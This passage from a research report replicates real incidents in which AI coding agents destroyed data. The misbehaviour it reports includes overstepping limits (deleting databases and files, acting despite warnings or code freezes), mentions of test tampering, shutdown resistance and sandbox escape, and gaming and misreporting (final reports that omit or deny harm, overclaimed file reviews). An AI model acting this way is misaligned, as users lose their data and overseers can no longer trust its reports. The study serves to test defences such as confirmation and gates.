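Differences between the replicated situations explain 75 percent of the variance in harm rates, and differences between the five models explain 2 percent. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. All five are recent, though, and a wider selection would probably have made the choice of model look more important, because older or weaker models reproduced 23 of those 51 incidents in unchanged replications.

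### How the catalog's labels fit the three explanations

Wang and colleagues also labeled each incident with one root cause. Four labels cover 61 of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm. For each of the four, the table shows the explanation it most resembles and the range of harm rates across the five models in the replications with that label.

| Label | Real-world incidents | Harm with the hazard | Closest explanation |
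|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | 17–21% | False belief |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | 29–44% | Permission settings |
| Goal overreach | 10 | 21–45% | Misclassified authorization |
| Instruction disregard | 7 | 0–30% | Misclassified authorization |

"Wrong target" means the agent acted on the wrong environment, database, path, recipient or account, or used the wrong amount or unit. This usually happens because of a false belief, but the label describes only what the action affected. For example, an agent might add `~/` to a deletion command without working out how the shell will interpret it. The incident would be labeled "wrong target", even though the agent's mistake was failing to predict the command's effect.

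Labelers apply "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fits and the agent did roughly what the user asked but took a drastic step that a human process would have held for approval. When Antigravity emptied a drive in Turbo mode, the missing approval step was part of the cause, but labelers following these rules would classify the deletion as a wrong target. The catalog's count of 21 "unchecked authority" incidents therefore probably understates how often permission settings contributed.

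"Goal overreach" includes agents that go beyond their task, which matches Anthropic's overeager actions, as well as agents that tamper with tests, resist shutdown or escape from a sandbox. An agent can do those last three things knowing that nobody authorized them, so misclassification need not be involved. The label has little to do with accidental deletions by coding agents. It applies to 27 of the 199 incidents eligible for replication, and 21 of those 27 come from AI companies' own evaluations, while only one comes from a coding agent at work.

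"Instruction disregard" means breaking an explicit rule, such as a code freeze, the labeling guide's example. An agent may break a freeze because it doesn't recognize a command as a change. If it recognizes that the command is forbidden and runs it anyway, none of the errors in this table explains its choice, though a gate could still have stopped the command. The Replit incident fits this label well, but the rebuild tests a different cause, the shared database.

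For coding agents alone, false belief looks more important. Excluding 31 incidents that involved untrusted instructions or components leaves 36 eligible coding incidents, and 21 of them are wrong-target cases. However, most of the catalog's evidence comes from after 2025. It contains 13 eligible incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026.

### Changing one element at a time

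To find out why agents took the harmful step, the researchers reran the sessions, changing one thing at a time. They reran each model on the 7 to 11 replications in which it had caused harm most often. Most of these replications involved no attacker.

| Change | Sessions with harm, across models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Note giving the hazard only | 58–82% |
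| Note giving the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| Rule restated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |

Not every replication has a rule or a safe method, so the last three rows cover fewer situations than the others.

Restating the rule did little, so repeating a prohibition after an agent breaks it may not help much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded best to a note that named the hazard and its consequences. In the Replit rebuild, the note warned that running the tests would delete the production database. With such notes, Sonnet caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions. The neutral note was equally long, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop.

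When the note described the hazard but not the consequence of the action, harm by Sonnet fell only to 58 percent. A true belief about the target was often not enough to prevent harm without information about what the action would do. This is evidence for misclassification as well as false belief. The longer warning may also have worked partly because it sounded more alarming, since the neutral note controls for length but not tone.

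Such warnings are hard to use in practice because somebody has to know about the hazard before the agent reaches it. Someone who already knew that the tests would drop a production table could simply set the harness to block the tests. A warning is more useful when the same action is sometimes legitimate and the agent can take a safer route.

Agents often didn't take a safer route that already existed. In some replications, the project had a command that ran the tests against a temporary database, but the harm rate was still 67 percent or more when the task didn't mention it. Naming the command in the task lowered the rate much further. For GPT-5.6 Sol, removing pressure from the task also lowered the rate, to 16 percent.

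The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini. In 64 of them, the hazard had appeared in a tool output before the agent did the damage. The agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164 sessions, though in 15 it quoted the evidence without treating it as a risk. These agents can evidently fail to read a relevant fact, or read it and fail to draw the right conclusion.

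### Repeating the harmful step

Rerunning a whole session gives the agent many chances to take a different path. Wang and colleagues therefore also cut 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times. They repeated this with one edit at a time to the text the model had received. They counted an edit as a cause if it at least halved the harm rate, the statistical intervals didn't overlap, and a neutral note didn't have the same effect.

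| Finding | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Removing the task's request for the step, or its pressure, halved harm | 63 |
| A warning halved harm whether it came early or late ("never saw the hazard") | 53 |
| Restating the rule in the user's message halved harm | 32 |
| No edit halved harm, even a warning just before the step ("saw the hazard, acted anyway") | 42 |
| The model rarely repeated the step | 14 |

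Sixty-two sessions had multiple causes. In 118 sessions, at least one edit removed the harm. The researchers also tested other edits, such as removing a third party's text. Another 34 sessions fit none of the causes and neither of the table's last two rows.

The names in quotation marks go a little beyond the evidence. "Never saw the hazard" is inferred from the fact that a warning helped, but the transcripts suggest that some of those agents may have already had the information and failed to use it. "Saw the hazard, acted anyway" describes what the model did after the researchers inserted a warning, and it might not have known about the hazard in the original session.

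The test for a cause is also strict. With five repeats on each side, the 95 percent intervals do not overlap only if harm falls from all five runs to none. A warning that reduced harm from five runs to one would fail the test, so warnings may have reduced harm in some of the 42 sessions without passing it.

Even so, the models differ too much for a single explanation. DeepSeek acted despite a warning in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and none of its sessions fell in the "never saw" group. Luna had 16 of its 34 harmful sessions in that group, and none in which it acted regardless of every edit. Better information about the target would have prevented many of Luna's mistakes, but a gate would have been a safer remedy for DeepSeek.

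The 63 sessions in which the task encouraged the step are the hardest to assign to a cause. If a user asks for a command without knowing what it will destroy, the agent has permission to run the command but not necessarily to cause the damage. The `make migrate` request that also dropped three tables was similar. If the user and the agent share a false belief, the agent can follow its instructions faithfully and still destroy data.

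### Confirmation, newer models and shipped products

In some replications, the agent had to ask a simulated user before acting, and the user approved only actions that the task had asked for. None of the five models caused harm in its 27 sessions, but GPT-5.6 Luna finished only 7 of its 27 tasks (26 percent), compared with 40 percent in sessions without a defense. The agent may have stopped to wait for an answer, or the user may have refused a step the task needed.

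The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it. Gemini, for instance, completed 21 of 27 tasks with it and 120 of 234 without. The task mixes differed, so these figures don't show that confirmation helps agents finish, but they do suggest that it needn't stop most work. The perfect safety record is weaker evidence about real approval prompts, because the simulated user checked every request, whereas Anthropic's human testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

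Defenses that relied mainly on instructions or labels did worse than confirmation. Across the five models, agents caused harm in 26 of 198 sessions with these defenses, compared with 26 of 730 sessions in which a check in the tools limited what the agent could do, for example through restricted credentials. Again, the replications differ between the groups, and many involve attackers, but the difference is consistent with the evidence that a written freeze is weaker than a gate.

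A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12 percent of sessions with the hazard. This result covers only 63 of the 108 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a setup error left out 15. On the same 63, the five earlier models caused harm in 15 to 35 percent of sessions. Sonnet 5.5's 95 percent interval runs from 9 to 18 percent, so it may not be safer than the best of them. It avoided harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models caused it.

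Wang and colleagues also ran ten replications of destructive actions in two shipped products, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol, both with approval prompts switched off. In the Replit rebuild, both agents noticed the freeze and asked for permission, and neither deleted the rows in three sessions. A model can therefore check with the user even when no setting requires it. But three sessions without a deletion are weak evidence of reliability, because the usual margin of error still allows a true harm rate as high as 56 percent.

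In one replication, both products repeated the original agent's mistake in three of three sessions, while the matched controls lost no files. Apple's iCloud can move a file's contents off a computer and leave an empty placeholder behind. In the original incident, Anthropic's Cowork agent was reorganizing documents when it copied a folder of these placeholders and then deleted the originals. The copies were empty, so the user lost the files.

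The agent clearly acted on a false belief, that the copy was complete. Deleting a folder after making a complete copy is reasonable, and the placeholders passed the user's own check. The agent already knew that `rm` is destructive, so a warning would have added no new information. Sonnet 5.5 no longer made this mistake.

### What the rebuilds can't settle

ROGUE-AI's headline figure of 89 percent of replications reproduced doesn't describe current models. The five current models reproduced only 57 of the 108 replications, or 53 percent, in the main runs. The total rose to 96 after the researchers tried older and weaker models, gave agents more turns, or restored product details that the first build had left out. They made the same changes to the controls, so the comparison remained fair.

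The 12 incidents that nobody could reproduce include the simulated-cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions. The published reports describe the harmful command but give little detail about the conversation and tool outputs that came before it, so the builders had to guess what those contained. In the DataTalks.Club case, for example, the agent unpacked an old archive before it ran `terraform destroy`. A rebuild that supplies the old state file without a convincing history may leave out what misled the agent, so a failure to reproduce an incident doesn't show that the report was false.

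The missing history also affects the replication of Summer Yue's inbox deletion. GPT-5.6 Luna caused no harm in 30 repeated sessions. It may be more careful than the model Yue used, or the replication may have left out part of her setup. The same uncertainty applies to Replit, whose agent ran on older Claude models that were not among the five. Reproducing the mistake shows that it can still happen, but it can't establish what an older model was responding to in July 2025.

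Which incidents reproduce also depends on who builds the replication. As a test, GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the existing versions. Harm occurred at similar rates overall, in 11 of 30 sessions with the ten new builds that passed their tests and 11 of 33 with the originals. But only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same outcome, repeating or not, in both versions. The average across many incidents is therefore more reliable than the result for any one.

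Seven replications also lacked a control that properly isolated the hazard, so part of the measured difference may come from something else. Models might have recognized famous incidents from their training data, too. When the researchers showed three models the opening of each replication, the models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108, so recognition probably had little effect on the totals.

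Models also assigned the catalog's labels. Two worked independently, and a third settled their disagreements about 134 of the 253 incidents. One researcher read 30 incidents and agreed with the final root cause in all of them. This suggests that obvious errors are rare, but a person checking a proposed label may accept it even when another would fit equally well. The counts of 23 wrong targets and 21 cases of unchecked authority are too close, and their definitions overlap too much, to show which cause is more common.

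### What agents reported afterwards

Wang and colleagues set aside the agents' explanations because these were often wrong or incomplete. Gemini's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6 Luna's did so in 18 of 49.

An agent may leave a deletion out of its report because it never noticed the deletion, not because it is trying to hide it. For example, an agent that wipes the records by running tests may truthfully report that it fixed the search and that the tests pass. A false belief can therefore cause both the deletion and its omission from the report.

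Successful work can easily hide damage in this way. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tested agents on harmless tasks in which they could cause unintended harm. Leading agents completed more than 95.1 percent of tasks on average but did so safely in only 37.0 percent. The tasks were designed to expose such harm, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary work. Still, a report that a task succeeded is little evidence that the agent caused no damage.

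Kaya and colleagues found fewer errors in the reports that agents did write. At least 26 of 616 reports on damaging trials, or about 4 percent, missed or denied the change. The agents had a dedicated reporting tool, and a report passed the automatic check if it named something that had changed, which is easy for an agent that has just typed `DROP TABLE orders`. The check flagged 49 reports, and the researchers reread them and found that 23 were accurate. They did not reread the reports that passed, so 4 percent is a minimum.

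Coding agents' reports on everyday programming work are also unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done. They found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support. Overstated success was the most common problem in a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them. One agent said it had repaired a database's setup routine, but the routine discarded every command it was supposed to run.

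Agents also exaggerate how much they have checked. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and used tool records to see which ones the agents opened. Agents skipped at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs they claimed a complete review, and in another 213 they didn't disclose the gap. So users can't rely on an agent's claim that it has checked every table before a cleanup.

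Even an accurate report leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzed 5,851 sessions and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary has to omit routine steps, and a good one would mention a deletion, but an agent that considers the deletion routine has no reason to mention it. The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan, which is when a user most needs to know what it did.

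Command logs are a better source because a full log shows which command ran and what the agent had read beforehand. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, includes 25 incidents that involve both overreach and deception. No agent in the listed incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.
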